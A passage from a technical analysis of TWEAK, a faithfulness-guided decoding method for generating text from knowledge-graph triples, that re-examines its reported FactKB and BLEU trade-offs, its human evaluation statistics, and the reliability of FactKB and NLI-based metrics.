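| NLI-B | 16.48 | 31.08 | 58.53 | 91.37 |
| HVM | 15.72 | 29.52 | 56.17 | 90.54 |

The loss per point of gain follows a similar pattern there. HVM loses 5.38 BLEU points for each FactKB point it gains, against 2.27 to 2.86 for the three NLI variants. With T5 on GenWiki, HVM loses 2.31, near the top of the NLI variants' range of 1.73 to 2.33. HVM's clear advantage on WebNLG therefore does not carry over to GenWiki, although it still lowers T5's BLEU the least.

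### The average in the abstract

Qiu and colleagues state in their abstract that the best TWEAK variants gain 7.17 FactKB points out of distribution and lose only 0.32 BERTScore points. The published scores show that these two numbers do not come from the same variants.

The table below, recalculated from those scores, lists the variant with the highest FactKB score and the TWEAK variant with the highest BERTScore for each of the four combinations of dataset and generator. All changes are relative to beam search.

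| Dataset and generator | Most faithful variant | FactKB gained | BLEU lost | BERTScore lost | Variant with the highest BERTScore | FactKB gained | BERTScore lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TekGen, BART | NLI-B+F | 3.63 | 3.77 | 1.95 | NLI-B | 1.23 | 0.01 |
| TekGen, T5 | NLI-F | 4.87 | 12.78 | 2.73 | NLI-B | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GenWiki, BART | NLI-B+F | 5.27 | 11.94 | 1.38 | NLI-B | 2.24 | 0.30 |
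| GenWiki, T5 | NLI-B+F | 14.90 | 25.72 | 3.08 | HVM | 2.87 | 0.69 |
| Mean | | 7.17 | 13.55 | 2.29 | | 1.71 | 0.32 |

The gain in the abstract is the mean for the most faithful variants:

$$\frac{3.63 + 4.87 + 5.27 + 14.90}{4} = \frac{28.67}{4} = 7.17$$

The loss is the mean for the variants with the highest BERTScore:

$$\frac{0.01 + 0.28 + 0.30 + 0.69}{4} = \frac{1.28}{4} = 0.32$$

No variant is best on both faithfulness and output quality in any of the four cases. The abstract's figures, a gain of 7.17 FactKB points and a loss of 0.32 BERTScore points, come from different variants. The variants that gained 7.17 FactKB points lost 2.29 points of BERTScore and 13.55 points of BLEU. Those that lost only 0.32 points of BERTScore gained 1.71 FactKB points.

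More than half of the average gain comes from a single case, T5 on GenWiki. Without it, the most faithful variants gain 4.59 points on average. Using HVM throughout would raise FactKB by 1.96 points but lower BLEU by 4.13 points and BERTScore by 1.19.

The abstract's in-distribution figures, a gain of 2.24 points in FactKB and a loss of 0.14 in BERTScore, do come from the same system, HVM. On WebNLG, it has the highest FactKB and the highest BERTScore of the TWEAK variants with each generator. Its average BLEU loss is 1.36 points.

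### Inputs with more facts

A longer list of triples gives the generator more chances to make a mistake and the verifier more claims to check. Qiu and colleagues split the WebNLG test set by the number of input triples and compared HVM with NLI-B+F, using BART.

| Triples in the input | Examples | FactKB, HVM | FactKB, NLI-B+F | BLEU, HVM | BLEU, NLI-B+F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 908 | 18.11 | 18.06 | 64.18 | 63.48 |
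| 2 to 4 | 2,196 | 33.47 | 32.67 | 50.22 | 48.59 |
| 5 to 7 | 620 | 43.17 | 40.81 | 46.26 | 45.23 |

HVM's lead in FactKB grows from 0.05 points for a single triple to 0.80 for two to four and 2.36 for five to seven. The longest inputs make up 17% of the examples but account for about 45% of HVM's overall lead. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to HVM judging each triple separately. The single-triple results fit this explanation, because the NLI model has no triples to join there and the two verifiers score almost the same. HVM's lead in BLEU ranges from 0.70 to 1.63 points and does not grow with input size.

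The comparison omits ordinary beam search, so it shows which verifier handles long inputs better but not how much either improves on having no verifier. FactKB scores also rise with the number of triples, from about 18 to above 40, although longer inputs should be harder to describe faithfully. The score evidently depends on more than the number of errors, and the differences between the three groups are much larger than the two or three points that TWEAK gains.

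### Wider beams

A wider beam gives the verifier more candidates to promote. Qiu and colleagues tested beam sizes of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 15 with BART on WebNLG, this time using the same size for beam search and TWEAK.

HVM's FactKB advantage over beam search grew as the beam widened. Its BLEU was lower than beam search's, but the gap stopped growing once the beam reached four. Beyond that point, a wider beam therefore increased the faithfulness gain with little further loss in BLEU, at least for this verifier and dataset. The experiment also resolves the concern about unequal beam sizes for BART, but there is no equivalent test for T5, which had the wider beam with TWEAK in the main WebNLG results.

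The choice of verifier matters more with a wide beam. At a beam size of two, HVM was slightly less faithful than NLI-B+F, but it moved ahead as the beam widened, and its lead grew until the beam size reached ten. Its lead in BLEU also grew steadily. A weaker verifier may benefit less from a wide beam because a larger pool gives it more chances to score an incorrect candidate highly, as Falke and colleagues' reranking of 100 summaries suggested. Each extra candidate also requires more computation, which Qiu and colleagues list among TWEAK's limitations.

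### The human comparison

Qiu and colleagues also asked people to compare T5's outputs with TWEAK and with beam search on 127 WebNLG inputs. The graders were full-time members of an in-house annotation team with native-level English. They saw two outputs side by side and rated one as better than, similar to or worse than the other, or said they could not decide. They rated faithfulness, completeness (whether the output captures all of the input) and readability separately.

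The results are win rates among the pairs that the graders did not mark as similar. A rate above 50% favours TWEAK.

| Compared with beam search | Faithfulness | Completeness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI variant | 56.06% | 56.67% | 36.07% |
| HVM | 59.09% | 56.06% | 45.83% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that both variants beat beam search on faithfulness and completeness but are less readable. Leaving out ties makes the differences look larger than they are over all 127 inputs, and readers can use the published percentages to estimate how many pairs remained.

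Among fractions with a denominator of 127 or less, only 37/66 rounds to 56.06%. For faithfulness, the graders therefore judged 61 of the 127 pairs to be similar, preferred the NLI variant's output in 37 and did not prefer it in 29, a net gain of eight outputs, or 6% of the sample. For HVM, 59.09% fits 39/66, which would be a net gain of 12 outputs, or 9%, but it also fits 13/22, 26/44, 52/88 and 65/110.

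A sign test gives the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each pair that is not a tie, would produce a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. That probability is about 39% (p = 0.39) for 37 wins out of 66 and about 18% for 39 out of 66. Even the most favourable count for HVM, 65 out of 110, gives p = 0.07. Neither result on faithfulness meets the usual threshold of 0.05, and the two variants differ by only two wins if both counts are out of 66. The completeness results are equally inconclusive.

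The evidence for a loss of readability is somewhat stronger, but only for the NLI variant. Its win rate of 36.07% fits 22/61, which gives p = 0.04. It also fits 44/122, with p = 0.003, but that would mean the graders found only five pairs similar in readability. HVM's 45.83% could easily be chance, since every count that fits it gives a p-value of about 0.4 or more. One result at 0.04 among six comparisons is also weaker evidence than the same result alone. But the NLI variants had much larger BLEU losses than HVM with T5, so the human and automatic results both suggest that the NLI approach loses more quality than HVM in exchange for faithfulness.

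These tests count every pair TWEAK did not win as a loss. Qiu and colleagues exclude only the pairs marked as similar, so the graders may have been undecided on some of the rest. If so, TWEAK's true balance of wins and losses is somewhat better on all three qualities.

HVM may still improve faithfulness even though the difference is not significant. If HVM really wins 59% of untied pairs, a study with 66 such pairs would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. Reaching it 80% of the time would take about 235 untied pairs, or roughly 450 inputs if about half of the pairs are ties. Small samples are common in this field. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices, reports a median of 100 generated texts per human evaluation. Card and colleagues find that a typical design with 100 items and three raters can detect only quite large differences.

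*Diver* (2024) describes another decoding method that checks candidates against the input, with a human evaluation of about the same size. Annotators compared its outputs with those of other decoding methods on 128 restaurant descriptions from E2E, and in most cases it won between 48.44% and 62.50% of the comparisons on faithfulness. Those figures match 62 and 80 wins out of 128, so the denominator includes any ties. The win rates reported for Diver and HVM look similar but are not directly comparable, because HVM's 39 wins would be 31% of 127 on the same basis.

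The graded sample also has more long inputs than the test set. Qiu and colleagues drew it evenly across inputs of one to seven triples, so about three in seven had five or more, compared with one in six in the test set. HVM had its largest lead over the NLI variant on these long inputs, so its human win rate may overstate how often it would improve a typical WebNLG text. The graders saw no outputs from TekGen or GenWiki, where TWEAK gained the most in FactKB and lost the most in BLEU.

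## Why a heavier faithfulness weight lowers quality scores

The quality loss from TWEAK depends on the faithfulness weight α. Qiu and colleagues ran it with BART at a range of weights, starting from α = 0 (ordinary beam search), and plotted FactKB and BLEU at each. On WebNLG, a larger α raised FactKB in almost all settings and lowered BLEU. HVM had a higher BLEU than NLI-B+F at every weight, and a higher FactKB from α = 6 upwards. On TekGen and GenWiki, HVM again had the higher BLEU at every weight, but NLI-B+F was more faithful.

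These curves include only one of the three NLI variants. The WebNLG curves come from the test set, so they can't show how well a user would do if they had to pick α in advance. The same α has different effects with the two verifiers because their scores are on different scales.

### The weight as an exchange rate

The weight α sets how many points of log-probability a candidate may lose for each point it gains from the verifier. Suppose the generator gives one finished text a log-probability of −4.0 and another −6.5, which makes the first about 12 times as probable. The verifier puts the probability that the facts support the text at 0.30 for the likelier text and 0.90 for the other. (All four numbers are invented.)

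If the verifier's score is the logarithm of its probability, as in HVM and the critic, the better-supported text wins when

$$-6.5 + \alpha \log 0.90 > -4.0 + \alpha \log 0.30 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha > \frac{2.5}{\log 3} \approx 2.3$$

If the sum uses the probability itself, the threshold for α is 2.5/0.60, or about 4.2, so the two rules choose different texts at α = 3. The NLI variants work this way if their entailment score is a probability.

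| α | Logarithm: likelier text | Logarithm: better-supported text | Direct: likelier text | Direct: better-supported text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | −6.5 | −4.0 | −6.5 |
| 1 | −5.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −5.6 |
| 3 | −7.6 | −6.8 | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| 8 | −13.6 | −7.3 | −1.6 | 0.7 |

Because the rule uses logarithms, it is the same as multiplying the generator's probability by the verifier's probability raised to the power α. At α = 8, a candidate with twice the support from the verifier can win even if the generator considers it up to 2⁸ = 256 times less probable. HVM averages over the triples, so doubling the support from one triple out of four makes up for a difference in generator probability of only 2² = 4 times.

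### What a larger weight guarantees

For a fixed set of finished candidates, a larger weight never lowers the winner's verifier score and never raises its log-probability. To prove this, write ℓ for a text's log-probability and *s* for its verifier score. Let *y* be the winner at weight α and *z* the winner at a larger weight β. Because each text wins at its own weight,

$$\ell(y) + \alpha s(y) \ge \ell(z) + \alpha s(z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell(z) + \beta s(z) \ge \ell(y) + \beta s(y)$$

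Adding the two inequalities cancels the log-probabilities and leaves

$$(\beta - \alpha)\,(s(z) - s(y)) \ge 0$$

Since β is larger than α, *s*(*z*) is at least as high as *s*(*y*). The first inequality then gives

$$\ell(y) - \ell(z) \ge \alpha\,(s(z) - s(y)) \ge 0$$

so the log-probability of *z* is no higher than that of *y*.

The second inequality also limits the loss in log-probability. If *y* is the generator's most probable candidate, which wins at α = 0, then the log-probability of *z* is lower by at most β(*s*(*z*) − *s*(*y*)), which is at most β when verifier scores lie between 0 and 1. Once the candidate with the best verifier score wins, raising the weight further does not change the output.

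The proof applies to reranking and holds for every input, and therefore for averages over a test set, but it does not cover BLEU. Texts with a lower log-probability often resemble the references less, because the generator learned from similar references, but there are exceptions. On TekGen with BART, ordinary beam search scored about a point lower on BLEU than greedy search, although beam search usually finds more probable texts. When Dušek and colleagues reranked restaurant descriptions by slot errors, BLEU rose because the chosen texts contained facts that the generator's most probable texts had left out.

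Nor does the proof mention FactKB. A higher verifier score brings a higher FactKB score only as far as the two measures agree.

### Why pruning breaks the guarantee

The proof holds only if the candidates are the same at both weights. In TWEAK, the weight α also determines which partial texts are kept at each step, so changing it changes the set of finished texts. A larger α can therefore produce a text with a lower verifier score.

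This example reuses the triple (Ireland, largest city, Dublin), with a beam of one and the NLI-F rule, which scores only the provisionally completed text. The numbers are invented.

| Text so far | Log-probability | Greedy completion | Support | Total at α = 1 | Total at α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin is the | −0.5 | Dublin is the capital of Ireland | 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Dublin is an | −1.5 | Dublin is an Irish city | 0.80 | −0.70 | 1.70 |

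At α = 1, the search keeps "Dublin is the". It then compares "capital", which has a log-probability of −1.0 and a support of 0.05, with "largest", which has −1.5 and 0.95. The totals are −0.95 and −0.55, so the search chooses "largest". If the generator assigns probabilities close to 1 to the remaining words, the output is "Dublin is the largest city in Ireland", with a support of 0.95 and a log-probability of about −1.5.

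At α = 4 the search drops "Dublin is the" before the word "largest" can appear. It ends with "Dublin is an Irish city", which has a support of 0.80 and a log-probability of about −1.6. The larger weight produces a text that is worse on both scores and leaves out the fact that Dublin is the largest city. A beam of two would have kept both beginnings, so wider beams should make it rarer for the search to drop a good beginning too early. Such early drops may be one reason why FactKB rose with α in almost all settings, but not every one.

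### Texts that the generator finds unlikely

BLEU falls partly because the verifier moves the search towards texts to which the generator gives a low probability. Fine-tuning raises the probability of texts like those in the training data, so the log-probability reflects grammar, natural word order and coverage of the facts. Choosing texts with a lower log-probability therefore risks making all three worse.

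Reranking limits this loss, as the proof shows. With verifier scores between 0 and 1 and α = 2, the selected text's log-probability is at most 2 below that of the generator's top candidate. In TWEAK, the bound applies only to the partial texts in the beam at each step, so the losses can add up across steps, as they probably did for NLI-B+F with T5 on GenWiki.

The loss also depends on how the verifier scores correct texts. If it gave every correct candidate the same score, a large α would only demote the incorrect ones, and the generator would choose among the rest. But an entailment model might give 0.80 to one correct sentence and 0.95 to another. At α = 8, this difference adds 1.2 points to the second sentence's advantage, enough for the search to choose it even if it is only a third as probable under the generator. The result is less natural wording with no error removed. HVM's scores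 for correct texts may lie closer together than the NLI model's, which would help explain its higher BLEU at every weight, but the published results do not include this comparison.

The evidence for this cause is indirect, because Qiu and colleagues did not publish the log-probabilities of the texts that TWEAK chose, but two results are consistent with it. DataTuner's classifier, which could choose only among finished texts, lowered BLEU by at most half a point. When TWEAK's graders saw a difference in readability, they preferred the NLI variant's output in only 36% of cases. Clumsy sentences and omitted facts make a text worse for readers, but low probability alone does not, because a correct and readable sentence can also be unusual.

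### Selecting the verifier's mistakes

Verifier errors are another cause. The program favors candidates with high verifier scores, and some of those scores are mistakenly high. As α increases, selection depends more on the verifier, so mistaken scores determine the choice more often.

A simple model shows how much of an apparent lead is real. Suppose a candidate's verifier score *s* is its true faithfulness *f* plus an error *e*. Across candidates, *f* and *e* are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ²*f* and σ²*e*. If one candidate scores higher than another, the expected difference in their true faithfulness is

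$$E[f_1 - f_2 \mid s_1, s_2] = \rho\,(s_1 - s_2), \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The number ρ, called the reliability, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a score that is pure noise.

Reliability (ρ) depends on the candidates as well as on the verifier. Suppose the verifier's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. In a varied collection of texts whose true faithfulness has a standard deviation of 0.3, ρ is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. The candidates in one beam may differ by only a few words, and their true faithfulness may have a standard deviation of only 0.05. Then ρ is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2, and four fifths of any difference in verifier score between two candidates is expected to be error. A verifier can therefore do very well on a test set of clear errors and still rank the texts in a beam poorly.

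In the example with log-probabilities of −4.0 and −6.5, the better-supported text led by 0.60 on the verifier's score. At α = 8, that lead is worth 4.8 points under the direct rule, which outweighs the text's 2.5-point deficit in log-probability. But with a reliability of 0.2, the expected true lead is only 0.12, worth 0.96 points at the same rate, so choosing that text is a mistake on average. A user willing to lose eight points of log-probability for one point of true faithfulness should set α to 8ρ, which is 1.6 here.

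More candidates make the problem worse. If all of them are equally faithful, the highest score is on average about 1.0 standard deviations of the error above the mean with four candidates, 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with 100. TWEAK selects again at every step, so the verifier's errors can affect the choice 20 times in a text of 20 words. Real errors are also less random than in the statistical model. An NLI model that gives low scores to unfinished sentences does so at every step, which moves the search in the same wrong direction each time.

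Experiments with summaries show a similar pattern. Wan and colleagues found that ranking by a single faithfulness metric often lowers the scores on the others, and Falke and colleagues' NLI reranker introduced slightly more errors than it removed.

A more recent result suggests that judges' flags become less reliable as the generator improves. Priyanka and colleagues compared the judgments of two language models with human labels on the same 110 WebNLG inputs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash flagged 21 T5-large outputs as unfaithful, and 11 of them were. It flagged six outputs from the newer Nemotron-3-Ultra, and only one was unfaithful. GLM-5.3-Flash was right about 11 of its 14 flags for T5-large and neither of its two for Nemotron. Nine of Nemotron's outputs contained unsupported additions, so the judges also missed nearly all of its real errors. The counts are small, and these judges read finished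 texts, but the pattern is what the formula predicts when there are few clear errors to find. If it holds, a given α would lower quality more and improve faithfulness less with a better generator.

TWEAK's results contain a likely case of an unreliable verifier lowering quality. With T5 on WebNLG, NLI-B lost about 14 BLEU points and gained only 0.2 points of FactKB. If the verifier's signal had been mostly sound, such a large change in the texts should have made them noticeably more faithful. When this happens, the reader gets a worse text with no fewer errors, and sometimes a new error in place of a correct statement.

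### Correct facts in different words

BLEU also falls when a text states the right facts in different words from the reference. Qiu and colleagues read TWEAK's outputs and found that the more faithful ones tended to differ more from the references. They illustrate this with three facts about the Aston Martin V8: it has a 5.3-litre engine, is assembled in the United Kingdom, and is related to the Aston Martin DBS.

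With beam search, BART wrote that the car "is 5.3 litres and made in the United Kingdom". With NLI-B+F, the output starts with the United Kingdom as "the location of the assembly of" the car and then mentions the "5.3 litres engine". Both outputs contain all three facts. The table shows how many of each output's word sequences also occur in the reference, ignoring capitalization and counting punctuation marks as words.

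| Length of sequence | Beam search | NLI-B+F |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 17 of 23 | 20 of 27 |
| Two words | 9 of 22 | 6 of 26 |
| Three words | 5 of 21 | 3 of 25 |
| Four words | 1 of 20 | 1 of 24 |

In both outputs, 74% of single words match the reference, so the difference comes from word order. In the beam search output, 41% of pairs of adjacent words match, compared with 23% in the NLI-B+F output. Two of the three extra matches come from writing "Aston Martin DBS" in full, where TWEAK's sentence has only "the DBS".

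TWEAK's sentence correctly gives 5.3 litres as the size of the engine, while the beam search sentence seems to give it as the size of the car. But TWEAK's phrase "the location of the assembly of" is stiff, and it follows the label of the input relation, "assembly", more closely than "made in" does. Verifiers may score such wording higher because it is close to the input. Wan and colleagues measured something similar in summaries. On 200 XSum articles, their lookahead method raised the share of summaries without factual errors by 30% in relative terms and lowered a score for rewording the source by 7%. If a verifier gives higher scores to text that is close to the triples, while BLEU gives higher scores to text that is close to human prose, a heavier faithfulness weight will lower BLEU even when every claim is correct.

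The references in WebNLG may make BLEU particularly sensitive to rewording. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Hallucination Mitigation in Natural Language Generation from Large-Scale Open-Domain Knowledge Graphs* that texts in hand-written datasets tend to follow monotonous templates, plausibly because only a few people wrote them. A generator fine-tuned on such texts learns the templates, which is partly why its most likely outputs match the references. Any decoding method that moves away from these outputs loses some matches, even if the new wording is no worse.

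Priyanka and colleagues' comparison of recent models shows that BLEU and faithfulness can diverge widely even without a verifier. On WebNLG, T5-large scored 58.57 on BLEU and GPT-5 mini, which they only prompted, scored 51.94. Yet the two judges found faithfulness errors in T5-large's outputs roughly two to three and a half times as often as in GPT-5 mini's. The judges miss many unsupported additions, so the true gap may be smaller. Across the study's six models, reference-based metrics correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.92, but with the judges' faithfulness scores at only 0.06 to 0.36.

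A drop in BLEU caused only by rewording is an artefact of measurement. But a single BLEU score cannot distinguish harmless rewording from clumsy wording that a reader would notice, and the Aston Martin sentence has a little of both.

### References with unsupported content

On some datasets, the references contain claims that the triples do not support. An output that sticks to the triples cannot match those claims, so it can score lower than an output that hallucinates them.

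One of the pairs that human evaluators checked for *Ontology-Free General-Domain Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation Dataset Synthesis* has a single triple, (Benedito de Lira, birthPlace, Alagoas). The text gives his date of birth, describes him as a Brazilian politician and lists the offices he held for Alagoas, but it doesn't mention where he was born. Here are two possible outputs, both made up for this comparison:

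| Output | Faithful to the triple | Word pairs shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Benedito de Lira was born in Alagoas. | Yes | 2 of 7 |
| Benedito de Lira is a Brazilian politician. | No | 6 of 7 |

A verifier that correctly preferred the first output would lower BLEU.

To estimate how common such mismatches are, the evaluators marked the triples missing from each text and the parts of the text that a reader could not infer from the triples. GPT-4o then did the same.

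| Dataset | Unsupported text, people | Unsupported text, GPT-4o | Unused triples, people | Unused triples, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 0.7% | 6.0% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| TekGen | 41.0% | 37.4% | 27.5% | 43.6% |
| GenWiki | 65.1% | 48.6% | 58.1% | 58.7% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because the evaluators disagreed. Their figures for unsupported text ranged from 14% to 57% on TekGen and from 35% to 78% on GenWiki. But all five evaluators and GPT-4o found far more unsupported text in both datasets than in WebNLG. Priyanka and colleagues also quote an estimate from earlier work of 0.84 unsupported entities and 0.92 unsupported relations per pair in TekGen. The unused triples matter too, because when a reference omits some facts, an output that covers them all contains words that the reference lacks.

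Shi and colleagues explain that better matching cannot remove the problem entirely, because a knowledge graph is far from complete and a Wikipedia sentence will often state facts for which no triple exists. They therefore shortened the sentences. For each triple, their program finds the shortest grammatical path between the two entities in the sentence. It then cuts everything before the first word on any of these paths and everything after the last. In a sentence about backup software, for instance, it removes a final clause that compares the software with an Apple product missing from the triples.

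They tested the method on GraphNarrative, their own dataset of 8.7 million automatically matched pairs. Three annotators found that trimming reduced the average number of unsupported entities per sentence from 1.16 to 0.31. Training T5-large on trimmed rather than untrimmed sentences had a larger effect, reducing unsupported entities per output from 1.64 to 0.26. Given only that Arthur Morry died in Brisbane, the model trained on untrimmed sentences added that he was 79.

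Trimming also raised BLEU. On TekGen, T5-large rose from 43.03 to 49.83 and BART-large from 41.51 to 48.32. These gains seem to come from both cleaner training data and cleaner test references. WebNLG's references are human-written and were not trimmed, so testing on them avoids mixing the two effects. When Shi and colleagues applied the two GraphNarrative models to WebNLG without further training, BLEU was 21.38 for the model trained on untrimmed sentences and 27.60 for the one trained on trimmed sentences. So when the references are clean, a generator that adds fewer unsupported claims can score higher on BLEU.

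A drop in BLEU is entirely an artefact when it comes from reference texts that contain claims the source doesn't support. It may even be a sign of success, as it probably was for the lookahead summaries of Wan and colleagues.

### How much of the loss is real

These causes overlap, but differences between the datasets help narrow them down. The WebNLG references contain almost no unsupported text, so reference noise can explain very little of the loss there. HVM's loss of one to two BLEU points could be mostly rewording, because its BERTScore hardly changed and its readability result was close enough to an even split to be chance. The NLI variants' larger losses with T5 are more likely to be real, because the graders also found the NLI outputs harder to read.

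Noise in the references is a weak explanation for GenWiki's BLEU losses, the largest in the study. The 65% figure describes GenWiki's automatically collected training texts, but human annotators produced its 1,000 test texts. In the statistics that Qiu and colleagues give, the test texts average 18.6 words and the training texts 29.2, as one would expect if the annotators left out unsupported details.

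The noisy training texts still matter because they teach the generator to add unsupported content. In the *Ontology-Free* experiments, a T5-large model trained on GenWiki's own data scored 36.14 BLEU on its test set, close to the 37.25 that Qiu and colleagues got with beam search. The same kind of model scored 45.85 when trained on a cleaner dataset of 5.85 million pairs. If TWEAK had only removed the unsupported additions, its BLEU on GenWiki should have gone up. It fell in every case, so the search must have damaged or reworded much of the remaining text. METEOR, which accepts synonyms, fell by about 12 points for NLI-B+F with T5, so synonyms alone cannot account for the drop in BLEU.

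TekGen is the hardest case to judge because its test references come from the same automatic matching as its training data. Scoring the same TWEAK outputs against both the original references and references trimmed with Shi and colleagues' program would show how much of the BLEU loss on TekGen comes from the references.

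## What the faithfulness and quality metrics can and cannot detect

Cleaner references would make BLEU a fairer measure on TekGen, but they would not improve the measurement of faithfulness. Qiu and colleagues measure faithfulness with FactKB, which its makers developed for summaries, not for texts written from triples. On WebNLG, the HVM variant of TWEAK gains only two to two and a half FactKB points, so errors in FactKB matter.

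### How FactKB works

FactKB is a classifier that estimates whether a summary is factual, given its source document. Feng, Balachandran and colleagues (2023) trained it in two stages, starting from RoBERTa, the language model that HVM also uses.

In the first stage, the model learned facts from YAGO, an encyclopedic database based on Wikidata. A program wrote the facts out as text and hid some of the names and relations, and the model learned to fill them in. The text came in three forms:

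- the facts about one entity, one after another
- a single fact with its object hidden, followed by the first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article
- a chain of linked facts, for example that a university is in Scotland and that Scotland is in Europe

Feng and colleagues trained a separate version of FactKB on each form. In the second stage, they trained each version on news summaries that people had labelled factual or non-factual. Qiu and colleagues do not say which version they used or how they turned the triples into the document that FactKB takes as input.

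On held-out news summaries, FactKB's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on factual and on non-factual texts) was 89%, and it found errors in names and relations better than earlier metrics did. On three sets of scientific claims, a kind of text it was not trained on, its balanced accuracy was between 58.5% and 64.8%, where guessing would give about 50%. The best earlier metrics reached 57% to 61%. Feng and colleagues did not test FactKB on lists of triples, which are probably even less like news articles than scientific papers are.

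### Support by the input or truth in the world

FactKB's second training stage teaches it to judge faithfulness, using labels for whether a summary agrees with its article. The first stage teaches it facts about the world, and knowing these facts may make it lenient towards a true statement that the input does not support. For the triple (Ireland, largest city, Dublin), a pure measure of faithfulness should reject "Dublin is Ireland's capital". FactKB might accept it, because the sentence is true and YAGO probably contains the fact. It might also give a lower score to a text that faithfully repeats a false triple.

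Neither Feng and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues tested whether FactKB rewards sentences that are true but unsupported by the input. The risk is greater here than with news, because the triples in WebNLG, TekGen and GenWiki are encyclopedic facts of the kind FactKB was trained on. If it does reward such sentences, it undervalues HVM, which learned to reject them.

A comparison with Priyanka and colleagues suggests that FactKB's level is also a poor guide to the number of errors. Their WebNLG test set has 1,862 inputs. TWEAK's has 3,724, exactly twice as many, and its groups with one, two to four, and five to seven triples are also each twice as large as theirs. Qiu and colleagues therefore seem to have used the same inputs and counted each one twice, which would give the WebNLG results less statistical power than 3,724 separate examples would. The last two columns are averages over the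 published rates for each input size.

| Triples in the input | FactKB, BART with HVM | T5-large outputs with a faithfulness error, DeepSeek as judge | The same, GLM as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.11 | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| 2 to 4 | 33.47 | 19.4% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 7 | 43.17 | 29.6% | 22.3% |

FactKB rises as the judged error rate rises. The rows are only roughly comparable because the generators differ, but BART with HVM is unlikely to make most of its errors on the easiest inputs. The pattern may arise because a single short triple is very different from a news article, and a longer list gives FactKB more words to match with the text.

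Comparing two decoding methods on the same inputs avoids only part of this problem. If one method writes longer texts or stays closer to the wording of the triples, its FactKB score could change even if the number of errors stays the same.

### Checking entailment in both directions

Natural language inference offers a more direct check. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, ran an existing NLI model in both directions, after a template had turned each triple into a simple sentence:

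1. To find omissions, the program takes the generated text as the premise and checks whether it entails each input fact in turn.
2. To find hallucinations, it joins all the facts into one premise and checks whether they entail the text.

A check passes if "entailment" is the most likely of the three labels. In one example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and is in the riverside area, and the text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gives a probability of 0.97 that the text entails the location and 0.04 that it entails that Blue Spice is a pub, so the pub fact counts as omitted. It gives a probability of 0.11 that the facts entail the text, so the text also counts as containing a hallucination.

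The first check identifies the missing fact. The second gives one result for the whole text, so it does not show which claim caused a failure. It also uses the joined premise that probably weakened TWEAK's NLI variants on long inputs.

On restaurant descriptions, the method agreed with a hand-written script about whether a text contained an error 93% of the time. On WebNLG, it agreed with crowd workers' ratings on just over 75% of texts. Its confidence scores had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with those ratings, compared with 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR, which both compare the text with human references.

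Dušek and Kasner then looked at 100 WebNLG texts on which their metric and the crowd workers disagreed, and judged the metric right on 42. The crowd workers had often marked down accurate texts for bad grammar. Dušek and Kasner concluded that the metric's true accuracy is higher than measured.

This re-examination was itself hard to repeat. In *Two Reproductions of a Human-Assessed Comparative Evaluation* (Huidrom, Dušek and colleagues, 2022), the two original annotators judged the same 100 texts again, and two new annotators judged them as well.

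| Annotators | Crowd rating correct | NLI metric correct | Neither, or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2020 | 51 | 42 | 7 |
| Original, repeated | 38 | 40 | 15 |
| New | 59 | 35 | 6 |

The totals are fairly stable, but the verdicts on individual texts are not. In the repeat, the original annotators gave the same verdict as in 2020 on only half of the texts, with a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.14. The new annotators matched the 2020 verdicts on 73% of texts (kappa 0.53). Part of the problem was that nobody had written down the instructions in 2020.

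Each of the four annotators in the reproductions judged the metric right in between 30 and 48 of the 100 disagreements. If the metric agrees with the crowd on 75% of all texts, its accuracy would be between about 82% and 87%, ignoring cases where both are wrong. Dušek and Kasner's conclusion therefore still holds, but the low agreement between annotators matters for other studies too. For example, Qiu and colleagues report no agreement figures for the graders who compared TWEAK with beam search.

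### When the verifier grades its own choices

A metric can be accurate on ordinary texts and still overstate the effect of a decoding method that uses it. The clearest case is DataTuner, the reranker by Harkous and colleagues, which used the same classifier to select outputs and to evaluate them. On WebNLG, the share of outputs judged accurate rose by 10.3 percentage points when measured by the classifier and by 4 points when measured by human raters.

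The gap follows from the way reranking works. Let *m* be the share of outputs that the reranker changes, *a* the share of discarded texts that really had an error, and *b* the share of their replacements that really have one. Then

$$\text{true gain} = m\,(a - b), \qquad \text{gain by the classifier's own count} = m$$

The classifier's count equals *m* because it labels every discarded text wrong and every replacement right. With *m* = 10.3 points and a true gain of 4 points, *a* − *b* is about 0.39, as it would be if, for example, 60% of the discarded texts and 21% of the replacements had errors. This is a rough estimate because the human figure comes from only 150 texts. The classifier's figure would be 10.3 points even if *a* and *b* were equal and the reranker had not reduced errors.

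Dušek and Kasner suggest also using their NLI metric as a reranker. Anyone who does so needs a different metric to measure the result, and even that is not always enough, because two metrics can make the same mistakes.

TWEAK avoids the direct form of the problem because it does not use FactKB to choose its texts. But FactKB and TWEAK's verifiers are all models that score whether one text supports another, and one verifier, HVM, starts from the same language model as FactKB. If both FactKB and the verifier give overly high scores to wording that copies the triples, choosing texts with the verifier will raise the FactKB score without removing errors. This could partly explain why NLI-B+F with T5 doubled the FactKB score on GenWiki while BLEU fell by more than two thirds. Only a human check of those outputs could show whether it does.

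### Twenty-nine metrics against human ratings

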